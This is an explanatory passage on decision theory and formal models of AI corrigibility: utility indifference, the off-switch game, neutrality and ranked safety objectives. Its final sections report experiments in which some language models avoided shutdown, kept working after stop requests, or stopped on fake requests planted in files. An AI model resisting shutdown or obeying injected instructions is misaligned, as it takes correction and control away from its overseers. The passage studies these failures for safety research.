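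Schwarz raises two further difficulties. If an agent makes the supposition while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, its probabilities become inconsistent, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. It is also unclear what else should change if the procedure gave a different answer in Newcomb's problem, including whether its answers to other problems would stay the same. Without a rule about this, the agent might choose an act in one case because of its advantages in another. Schwarz wonders why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who two-boxes, which is at least possible.

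Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may prove impossible, and that an FDT agent needs only a small part of that skill. In their formal version, the agent is given a graph of what depends on its procedure, just as a CDT agent is given a graph of causes. But Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, and nobody has done this for logical dependence. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs a fuller theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two procedures are similar enough.

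EDT and CDT can disagree even in fairly ordinary cases. Suppose two prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. One prisoner thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will choose as she does. Under EDT, her expected sentence is 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent, so EDT recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing.

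FDT's verdict depends on why the 80% figure holds. The other prisoner's choice depends on the same procedure if she reasons in nearly the same way, but it may not if the two merely have similar backgrounds. Whoever draws the graph has to decide whether to include that dependence, and can therefore adjust it in exactly the cases where FDT has no settled answer. FDT therefore covers fewer cases than its list of solved puzzles suggests.

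CDT and EDT also have drawbacks. CDT needs a notion of causation, and Bertrand Russell thought the word "cause" so misleading that philosophers should stop using it. CDT also has several versions, which may not be equivalent. EDT needs only ordinary conditional probabilities and always recommends the act that the agent would be happiest to learn she will do, but this can lead to the strange result of paying to avoid information. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An EDT agent knows that she would take both boxes after seeing the contents, and that the predictor would probably have foreseen this. Paying and then one-boxing is worth $890,000, compared with $11,000 for refusing to pay, so she pays.

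EDT can also lead an agent to make a worse choice because she expects to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a choice between $1 and $100 in which a cosmic ray very occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what she intended, after which she needs a $1,000 medical check. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence of a cosmic ray and looks like a net loss of $900. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief.

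Decision theories sometimes differ less than they seem to, because redescribing a problem can change a theory's recommendation just as switching theories would. The essay *CDT=EDT=UDT* explores how far this is true. In one example, a predictor simulates the agent facing two full transparent boxes, a small one with $100 and a large one with $1,000. If the agent cannot tell whether it is in the simulation, its choice might cause the predictor to fill the large box. Suppose the agent gives each possibility a 50% chance, and the real agent will take only the large box if it is full. Taking only the large box now gains $900 if this is the simulation and loses $100 if it is not, so CDT recommends one-boxing too. The essay's author no longer endorses the general programme but stands by most of the observations.

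### The case against FDT

William MacAskill accepts that a decision theory should help people get what they want, but thinks FDT fails badly by that standard. In the main example of his *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

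FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's procedure outputs Left, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and not placed the bomb, which saves the agent $100. That saving outweighs the one-in-10²⁴ risk of burning to death, unless such a death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that there is no longer any risk to weigh, since the agent can see the bomb, and that any theory should tell someone who knows the outcome of every act to choose the best one. CDT and EDT both recommend Right.

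Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied that the story leaves out how agents get into this position. An agent with a policy of taking Left will nearly always find the box empty, so the policy is best by the story's own probabilities. On this view, we should judge a choice by its expected value before the agent observes anything. Another reader pointed out that the story is ambiguous about what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and a theory like FDT can recommend Right.

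Demski's reply explains why someone would want to have the policy of taking Left, but it gives them little reason to follow that policy once they see the bomb. MacAskill suggests separating the question of which act is right from the question of what kind of person it is better to be. Under CDT, defecting can be the right act even though it is better to be the kind of person who cooperates, if other people can recognise that kind of person. FDT's defenders answer that a theory of rational choice reveals its own fault when it recommends becoming someone who ignores it.

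MacAskill also doubts that FDT recommends one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might rely only on knowing that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Her method would be nothing like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. Soares and Levinstein accept this for a similar case, in which the predictor looks only at eye colour. Their answer is consistent, but it makes FDT less appealing to anyone who favoured one-boxing because one-boxers get rich, since one-boxers would get rich in these cases too.

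A predictor's methods can range from crude statistics to a detailed simulation, with a long series of cases in between. Somewhere in that series, FDT would have to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing after a tiny change in the methods. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about where this happens, because there may be no fact about which procedure a physical system runs. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not, and omit it whenever an ordinary one would show it. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive".

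Schwarz, who reviewed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes a case in which FDT seems to make its followers worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he values even a miserable existence. So FDT recommends having children, and his life goes worse than that of a CDT agent in his position.

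One reader objected that the story is inconsistent. The father would have had the same reason to have children, and so would the grandfather, but the chain has to start with someone who did not. Schwarz answered that none of the examples need perfect prediction or perfect resemblance. If the father only probably reached the same decision, the man can exist and choose not to have children without contradiction. The objection does show that "this agent follows FDT" can be a surprisingly complicated assumption when it applies to a whole family.

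Schwarz offers a simpler way to design an agent that refuses to pay blackmail. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse, and one who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent. This removes some of the practical motivation for FDT, but such CDT agents would still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

### Choosing the theory whose followers do best

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge decision theories by how much agents gain by following them. They admit that no theory wins everywhere, because a mind reader could always reward people for following a rival. They therefore limit the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. But fairness is hard to define. A game could punish anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but that agent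 can never win, while followers of other theories might.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) gives the idea a firmer basis by treating decision theory as an experimental science. A pharmacologist varies the drug, holds other things constant, and sees how many patients recover. A decision theorist can do the same with thought experiments, but first has to choose what to vary. If the theorist varies the act in Newcomb's problem and holds the contents of the box constant, two-boxers get $1,000 more. If the theorist varies the decision theory that agents follow before the prediction, those with a one-boxing theory usually get $1 million.

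On this account, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which of these experiments measures rationality. Greene favours the second in many contexts, because it would be odd for rationality to hold back people who have accurate beliefs, unlimited time to think and no bad luck. The test also excludes payoffs that depend on the name of the agent's theory, much as a drug trial would exclude a comparison in which someone poisoned the patients who took the drug.

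In the experiment, neither smoking nor following a theory that recommends smoking affects who has the lesion, so smokers gain the pleasure and lose nothing. In the version of Death in Damascus where one city is better, everyone dies, but some people have a better last day. When the random coin is available, about half of those who buy it survive.

It is less clear that the test favours FDT. Greene starts the experiment at the moment the agent can adopt a theory. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent's theory cannot have influenced it, and Greene would say that such an experiment measures the process that produces agents. FDT would still recommend one-boxing. Greene examines three earlier success-based theories and finds none entirely satisfactory. Edward McClennen's, for example, has agents stick to their past resolutions, which does not help an agent who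 had not heard about the prediction beforehand. Greene also suspects that no theory is best in every suitable experiment.

Caspar Oesterheld makes the more basic objection that there is no agreed measure of which theory does better even in a single problem, and expects agreeing on a measure to be as hard as agreeing on a theory. In Newcomb's problem, for example, EDT does better if we compare the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, but CDT does better if we compare what each person could have won from the boxes in front of them. MacAskill likewise argues that CDT and EDT each do best by their own understanding of expected value.

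A computer tournament would not settle this, because someone would have to decide how often the players meet predictors, blackmailers and bombs, and whether to count only the problems they face or also the better problems that some theories help them reach. For example, agents who refuse blackmail may seldom receive a threat, but those who do lose more than agents who pay. Greene's method is an improvement because it makes these decisions explicit, but it cannot make them neutral.

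Sylvester Kollin thinks the comparison is flawed from the start because the theories disagree about what an agent is. For CDT and EDT, as philosophers usually present them, an agent is a particular physical person. For FDT, it is an algorithm, which may run in several places, so in the twin dilemma the FDT agent is in both rooms. On Kollin's view, FDT gets the better result because it defines the agent differently, so the case does not show that its way of evaluating choices is better.

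To show that such a success proves little, Kollin invents a "genetic decision theory" in which an agent is a set of genes. Identical twins would count as one agent and cooperate, so this theory also "outperforms" CDT. Critics replied that the theory is wrong about the world, since identical twins often make different choices and one could exploit the other. Kollin agrees, but takes this as a reason to assess views of agents by their accuracy before comparing winnings. The comparison should then keep the same view of agents and vary only the decision rule. EDT applied to algorithms, for example, may recommend smoking in the lesion case, because the choice is stronger evidence about the algorithm than about the lesion.

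Even if Kollin is right that FDT and CDT partly answer different questions, they still conflict, because the person in the room has to cooperate or defect. In the chess example, the conflict went away because a program can be easy to predict without deserving blame. Kollin's argument is more useful as a guide to where the evidence should come from. Observation can help settle whether a twin's choice really tracks one's own, which is partly a factual question, but not whether to evaluate a choice before or after seeing the bomb.

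### Acting without settling the question

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is right should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely. They recommend hedging, which means giving extra weight to the theory on which more is at stake.

One version of Newcomb's problem replaces the money with doses of a life-saving drug. The clear box holds one dose, the opaque box holds ten or none, and the predictor is perfect. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one-boxing saves ten lives and two-boxing saves one, a difference of nine. According to causal decision theory (CDT), two-boxing saves one extra life whatever is in the opaque box. If the chooser gives EDT a probability of r and CDT the rest, one-boxing is the better bet when 9r is greater than 1 − r, or r is above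 10%.

The argument becomes much stronger if other people's choices correlate with hers. Suppose 999 others face the same problem and will choose as she does. According to EDT, her one-boxing is evidence that all of them will one-box, so 9,000 lives are at stake. According to CDT, she cannot affect their choices, so only one life is still at stake. The argument now favors one-boxing if the probability of EDT is above about 0.011%. Altruism matters because a selfish agent would not count the lives that the others save. A very large universe might contain so many similar agents that almost any probability for EDT would be enough.

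Hedging requires a common unit for the stakes, which is often hard to find when theories differ on what is valuable. CDT and EDT can assign the same value to a life and differ only in the probabilities they use, so the comparison is easier here than in most disputes. More worryingly, a theory the agent thinks almost certainly false can determine nearly everything she does.

One critic tries to block the wager by giving EDT zero probability, arguing that its advice in XOR blackmail is clearly wrong. But ruling out a theory because of one piece of advice requires certainty that the advice is wrong, and if each theory has a case where its advice seems clearly wrong, the same standard might eliminate all of them. Anyone who gives FDT some probability also has to include it in the hedge. FDT agrees with EDT in the drug example and disagrees with it in XOR blackmail.

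A second objection accepts the hedging but disputes the stakes. A large universe might also contain "evil twins", agents whose choices correlate with hers in the harmful direction. If these were as common as the helpful ones, the good and bad news about distant agents would cancel, and the 10% threshold from the original example would return. Defenders of the wager answer that even an infinite universe need not contain equal numbers of both. Similar agents might well outnumber opposed ones, perhaps because the same pressures shape reasoning and values in many places. But the enormous stakes then depend on a guess about agents nobody can observe.

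## Models of corrigibility that agree on the simple shutdown case

Models of corrigibility are closer to engineering designs than decision theories are. Each describes preferences that designers could try to give an AI system so that it accepts correction. In the simple case where an overseer asks the system to stop, they all agree that it does.

A system that maximises a fixed measure of success may fail even this test, because it usually scores more by running than by stopping. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more exact result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the results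 of its acts, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and will reliably cause it to be pressed if it prefers what happens when somebody does.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out the request to stop. An agent that learns that its overseer wants it to stop has new evidence that carrying on would be harmful. It may also be reluctant to ignore a request, much as a dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. Thornley's theorem is therefore weak evidence that real systems will resist shutdown, but it is useful for comparing the models, because each avoids its conclusion in a different way. Utility indifference makes running and stopping equal in value. The off-switch game treats the overseer's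 request as evidence about which of the two is better. Thornley's proposal removes the agent's preference between running and stopping. Ranked safety objectives make the agent care directly about waiting for the overseer and leaving the button alone.

### Making the system indifferent

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues developed it in 2015. Suppose a delivery system has an expected score of 10 if it finishes its round and 0 if it stops. Its designers add 10 points to its score whenever the overseer presses the shutdown button. Its expected score is now 10 with or without the press, so it has no reason to prevent or cause it. After the press, the system switches to a goal that scores stopping above everything else. The added points are the same whatever it does next, so it stops.

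Because the compensation always has to equal what the system loses when the button is pressed, the system plans as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose the system could give up 1 unit of value to save work worth 5, which would otherwise be lost if the overseer pressed the button. Saving the work would reduce the loss by 5, so the compensation would also shrink by 5. The system would therefore give up 1 unit and gain nothing.

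Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the best Soares and colleagues could achieve was a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no preference for keeping the switch working.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on the robot's uncertainty instead of a compensating reward. In their game, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the act and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

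Suppose the robot thinks the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, she allows the act when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits.

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is worth

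0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. In general, if the act is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better exactly when e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the act is bad. The robot therefore defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure the act is good defers only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

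Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is perfectly rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the act's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

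σ² × (how strongly the human's approval responds to the act's value) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

An agent has more reason to wait for the human's decision when it is more uncertain, and less reason when the human has poorer judgment. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has the information to decide what it should do and the toddler does not.

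Later papers have generalised the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lets the robot have any beliefs and the human be irrational in any way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the robot estimate the human's preferences from signals, and proves that if she is not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

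### Neth's objections

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the game's reassuring result depends on assumptions that real systems may not satisfy. Suppose Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 on average if her answer always reflects her preferences, because Rob avoids the 10% of cases in which she would dislike the hotel.

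If Alice's answer is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. That threshold is much lower than the 10% chance that the booking is a mistake, because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a mistaken approval loses only 5. Alice could mislead Rob because of a bad telephone line, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Whatever the error rate, Neth can construct a case in which Rob is confident enough not to ask.

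Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken deferring to gathering free information. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information can never make an ideal agent expect to do worse. Neth replies that deferring also means giving up the option to ignore the answer. If Alice misleads Rob 2% of the time, hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer, while deferring is worth slightly less.

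Not every agent values free information. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that pays special attention to worst cases may reject information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic system has reason to doubt that it will always update correctly.

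The problem with the prior seems the most serious. The game was attractive because designers would not need to write down human preferences correctly. But if the robot defers only when its doubts are large enough compared with the human's error rate, designers have to get its initial beliefs about those preferences right, which may be just as hard. Neth accepts that a robot with sensible beliefs can be right to overrule an unreliable human, but the overseer needs the switch most when the robot's beliefs are strange.

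### Not comparing short runs with long ones

Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of the agent's operation from start to shutdown. The agent may prefer completing 20 tasks in two hours to completing 19 in two hours, but it has no preference between either of these and completing 10 tasks in one hour. This proposal does not depend on what the agent believes about human preferences.

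This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one would prefer the long one once a single extra task was added to it. Under Thornley's condition, no improvement to one trajectory makes the agent prefer it to the other. People have a milder version of this attitude when they can't choose between two careers, even if one starts to offer a slightly higher salary.

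The condition affects choices under uncertainty as follows. Suppose that shutdown will come after either one hour or two.

| | Chance of shutdown after one hour | Tasks done if so | Chance of shutdown after two hours | Tasks done if so | Expected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 80% | 10 | 20% | 20 | 12 |
| Prevent pressing | 20% | 9 | 80% | 19 | 17 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of tasks prevents the button from being pressed. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of time it could run before shutdown. Leaving the button alone gives 10 tasks instead of 9 if shutdown comes early, and 20 instead of 19 if it comes late, so the agent leaves it alone. Thornley calls this neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability from one length to another. The argument for neutrality needs a further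 premise, that competent agents don't accept a loss to change the odds among outcomes they do not rank. It also requires every length to remain possible whichever option the agent chooses. Thornley thinks this will be true of any agent sensible enough not to treat uncertain things as certain.

Under a stronger version of neutrality, the agent acts as if it could not affect the chance of shutdown at any moment, but still plans for it. If the chance of shutdown is 50%, using 1 unit to rescue work worth 5 saves 2.5 units on average, so the neutral agent saves its work, unlike the indifferent delivery system.

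Thorstad mainly objects that neutrality makes agents less useful, because a longer run is often worth having. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be richer if he doesn't pay. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. An agent that ignores its own effect on how long it runs will similarly miss good reasons to keep running, but ignoring that effect also makes it easy to switch off. Thornley presents neutrality as a fallback in case other efforts to make a system want the right things fail, so some loss of usefulness can be reasonable.

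### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five objectives, in order of priority: wait for the human's approval, leave the off switch as accessible as before, say only true things, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety objectives.

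Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible act incurs the full impact penalty of −1. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +7 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −7, a difference of 14. Waiting leaves the switch as it was, so acting gains nothing on that objective. Acting could gain at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task, or 13 in total. Because this is less than 14, the agent waits even if acting would earn the maximum task score.

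Nayebi also proves that, in a broad class of environments, maximising an ordinary reward cannot guarantee corrigibility, and concludes that designers should keep safety and performance separate. However, the weighted sum is still a single number. Its guarantee comes from including terms for waiting and for the switch, bounding every term, and choosing large enough weights.

In practice, engineers would train a system to estimate these scores, and the estimates would contain errors. For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety failure by a constant times (planning error + 4 × scoring error). With the weights above, the constant is 1 + 1/3 + 1, or about 2.33. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12%. Wider gaps between the weights lower the bound.

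The guarantee for many decisions covers only very short-sighted agents. A reward one step later counts for a fraction γ of its present value, and the theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ ÷ (1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum score. One of the margins is smaller than the impact objective's weight, and M is more than four times that weight because three other objectives have larger weights. The condition therefore fails unless γ is below 1/9, meaning that the agent values a reward now more than nine times as highly as the same reward one step later. Hardly any useful system would be so short-sighted. The theorem adds up the safety objectives over time, but they concern only the current step, so a version that enforced them separately at each step might avoid the problem.

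### Cases that separate the models

Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to do more than stop on request. In Thorstad's summary of their proposal, such a system also does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. The models differ on these further requirements and on cases where the overseer is wrong.

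Suppose an act is good with probability 0.9 and the overseer errs 20% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7, so the robot in the off-switch game doesn't wait. The indifferent and neutral agents stop when asked, however unreliable the overseer is, and Nayebi's agent always waits. Some of this disagreement arises because accepting correction is different from doing what is best for the human, and Nayebi proves that neither guarantees the other. But the driverless car's designer still has to decide whether the toddler can stop it. Nayebi also shows that ranked objectives benefit the human on average if the overseer reliably stops harmful acts and being switched off is not itself harmful.

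None of the models fully addresses how an agent might influence the overseer's wishes. Indifference and neutrality remove the motive for changing whether or when she presses the button, but they don't cover her many other wishes. The off-switch game treats her preferences as fixed. Neth notes that a proposal might change them, and worries that a system rewarded for satisfying preferences has a reason to make them easier to satisfy. Nayebi's agent is forbidden to say anything false, but it could still change what people want by choosing which truths to mention.

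A system may also create another system. The off-switch game does not cover this case, because it ends after one decision. According to Nayebi, indifference does not ensure that successors accept shutdown. Thornley acknowledges that it is hard to make an agent always prefer shutdownable successors, but observes that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too. Nayebi requires every successor to inherit the five objectives. This assumes the right verdict and leaves open how to check a successor that someone has altered. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

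The models differ most clearly over maintaining the shutdown mechanism. In the first off-switch example, the robot expects 6 with a working switch and a perfect overseer, and 2 without them. It would therefore give up as much as 4 to keep the switch working, or 4 − 10e if the overseer errs at rate e. A neutral agent would give up nothing, because repairing the switch only shifts probability towards earlier shutdown. The indifferent system has no reason to give anything up either. Nayebi's second objective subtracts the size of any change in how well the switch is expected to work, so it penalises repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a good one. That can't be the intention, and penalising only deterioration would be an obvious correction.

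*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes another design, a safety layer for utility-maximising agents. These agents acquire an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of worlds that are not hostile, but outside forces in a hostile world may be strong enough to break it.

| Case | Indifference | Off-switch game | Neutrality | Ranked objectives |
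|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable overseer asks it to stop | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| Overseer is often mistaken | stops | may not wait | stops | waits |
| Influence on the overseer's wishes | only as regards the button | no verdict | only as regards shutdown | forbids falsehoods |
| Creating a successor | no requirement | no verdict | no guarantee | successor inherits the objectives |
| Paying to keep the switch working | no | yes, up to a limit | no | no, and repairs count against it |

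### Applying the criteria

Ranked objectives cover the most cases, with at least a partial verdict in every row of the table. This is an advantage only if the extra verdicts are right, and the one about repairs looks wrong.

The off-switch game is the most unified of these models. The robot's doubt explains both why it waits and why it maintains the switch, so if such a robot spent resources on repairing the switch, that is evidence that it would also wait for an answer. Nayebi's agent has separate objectives for waiting and for maintaining the switch, and a designer could delete one without affecting the other. This is closer to a list of rulings, which is less elegant but has an advantage in safety work, because the off-switch robot loses its reasons for both behaviors at once if its doubt disappears.

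Neutrality is the simplest framework because it refers only to how long the agent runs and does not require designers to describe human preferences. The off-switch game needs initial beliefs about those preferences and a model of human error, and designers can adjust both almost without limit. Ranked objectives need five scoring rules and five weights. Any weights with large enough gaps between them give the same verdicts, so the choice of weights matters less, but designers can still define "impact" in many ways.

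So the criteria favour three different models. Utility indifference comes closest to elimination, because it agrees with neutrality in every or nearly every row of the table and does worse in the example about saving work. Its one clear advantage is that it keeps the ordinary assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes.

### Whether corrigibility is a simple concept

The models described so far add corrigibility to a system that also has a task. In 2024 Max Harms proposed making corrigibility the system's only goal. The system would aim to help its overseers understand and correct it, and would do other work because they asked for it. It would have no separate goal that could conflict with correction. The proposal is attractive if corrigibility is a single, fairly simple idea that a system could learn, rather than a collection of unrelated rules.

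Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that corrigibility is simple only within a mistaken picture of human beings. People tend to think of a person's will as an ultimate cause, itself uncaused. This picture makes manipulation easy to define. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press came from Bob's will, not Ahmed's. A corrigible system is then one that lets important events come from its overseer's will. But a person's desires also have causes, including hunger, upbringing and conversations with other people, and no point in this chain of causes stands out as the place where the will begins.

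We also use words that build in approval or disapproval. For example, we call someone's influence on us "advice" or "manipulation" depending on whether we like how they influenced us. Byrnes doubts that this distinction has a precise definition, or at least one that would help to build safe AI.

Harms admits to having no formal way to separate good influence from bad. As a stopgap, the formal measure compares the human's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalises any difference. It would therefore discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that any true and relevant fact can change what someone wants, but after Harms replied, Byrnes allowed that this might be an overstatement.

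Byrnes considers several replacements. We could ask whether the AI moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, but such reflection may not have a definite result, and it isn't clear how to train a system to care about it. We could require the AI not to care what people end up wanting. That fits the ordinary idea of manipulation well, but a good teacher cares whether the pupil understands, and beliefs and desires are hard to separate. Limiting the AI's overall impact does not help either, because good advice can change a person's life as much as bad advice.

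This is the problem of language dependence from the discussion of simplicity, but here it has practical consequences. "Respect the overseer's will" is short in a language that treats the will as an uncaused source of action, but it may need a long list of conditions in a language that describes how people come to want things. Byrnes expects a capable AI to end up with concepts closer to the second language, since they predict people better. The AI might then interpret the instruction in a way its designers did not intend, or find that it has no clear meaning.

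John Wentworth replies that there may be a natural concept of corrigibility. He argues that a general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the system could not solve complicated problems. So any general intelligence must have a way for its parts to cooperate without overriding one another's goals, and the same principle might apply between an AI and its overseer. Byrnes answers that people do not have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater before a party keeps the party in mind and so doesn't ruin the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth points out that people sometimes get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for.

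Wentworth gives a reason to look for a simple concept but concedes that he does not supply one. Until someone does, Byrnes's criticism is a serious problem for Harms's plan, which depends entirely on the system having the right concept. The criticism matters less for indifference and neutrality because they refer only to a button or to the length of a run, but this also means they leave out most of what the overseer wants.

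### Experiments with trained agents

In experiments that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to satisfy Thornley's condition. The agents could collect coins on small grids for a limited number of steps, and some squares held a button that delayed shutdown. The agents earned less reward if they repeatedly chose runs of the same length.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose an agent plays two rounds and cannot remember the first. Each round earns a reward of 1, but the second earns only half that if the agent repeats its first choice of length. An agent that always chooses the short run earns 1.5. One that chooses at random between short and long earns 1.75 on average, because it avoids the penalty half the time. Without memory the agent cannot alternate on purpose, so random choice is best.

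The experimenters measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if they are equally likely and about 0.47 if the agent chooses one of them 90% of the time. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. If the two lengths are equally common, an agent that collects the only coin within reach on short runs and three out of four on long ones has a usefulness of 0.875. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

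Thorstad notes that an agent can have high usefulness in this sense and still collect a low total. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten, an ordinary agent delays shutdown and collects ten. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the long run offers a thousand coins instead, the neutral agent averages about 500. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs in this way from the everyday meaning of "useful".

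The experiment also tests only the first step of Thornley's argument, showing that training can produce agents that choose at random between lengths. Thornley argues that such agents will leave the button alone every time, as an overseer wants, when delaying shutdown has a drawback and every length remains possible.

Tests of large language models, which were not trained to follow any of these designs, show how often ordinary training leads a model to accept shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading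 models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that much of it came from unclear instructions.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of tasks and settings. It inserted stop requests into records of software work and gave each model a way to check that the request came from an authorised operator. The 63,000 tests covered seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings and ten positions in each record. Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the second set of programming tasks, where Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped every time.

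Checking made a large difference. In an earlier run on the same set without it, Qwen failed to stop 47.5% of the time and Fable 5 failed 23.0% of the time. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake stop requests in files that the AI models read, where the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. The simple case therefore assumes that the system knows who is asking, which the models of corrigibility mostly take for granted. The off-switch game can include doubt about who is asking in the error rate e, but the other three models have no obvious place for it.

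Doubt about the request was the most common stated reason for not stopping on the second set of tasks, at 38.6% of failures. In the developer sessions, the system explained 25.8% of failures by saying that the task came first, and 60.8% of failures occurred after it had confirmed that the request was genuine. Misplaced doubt would fit a badly calibrated off-switch robot, and ranked objectives are meant to prevent a system from putting the task first. But Biyani and colleagues warn that stated reasons may not be the real ones, and when a system does stop, we can't tell from that which model describes it best.

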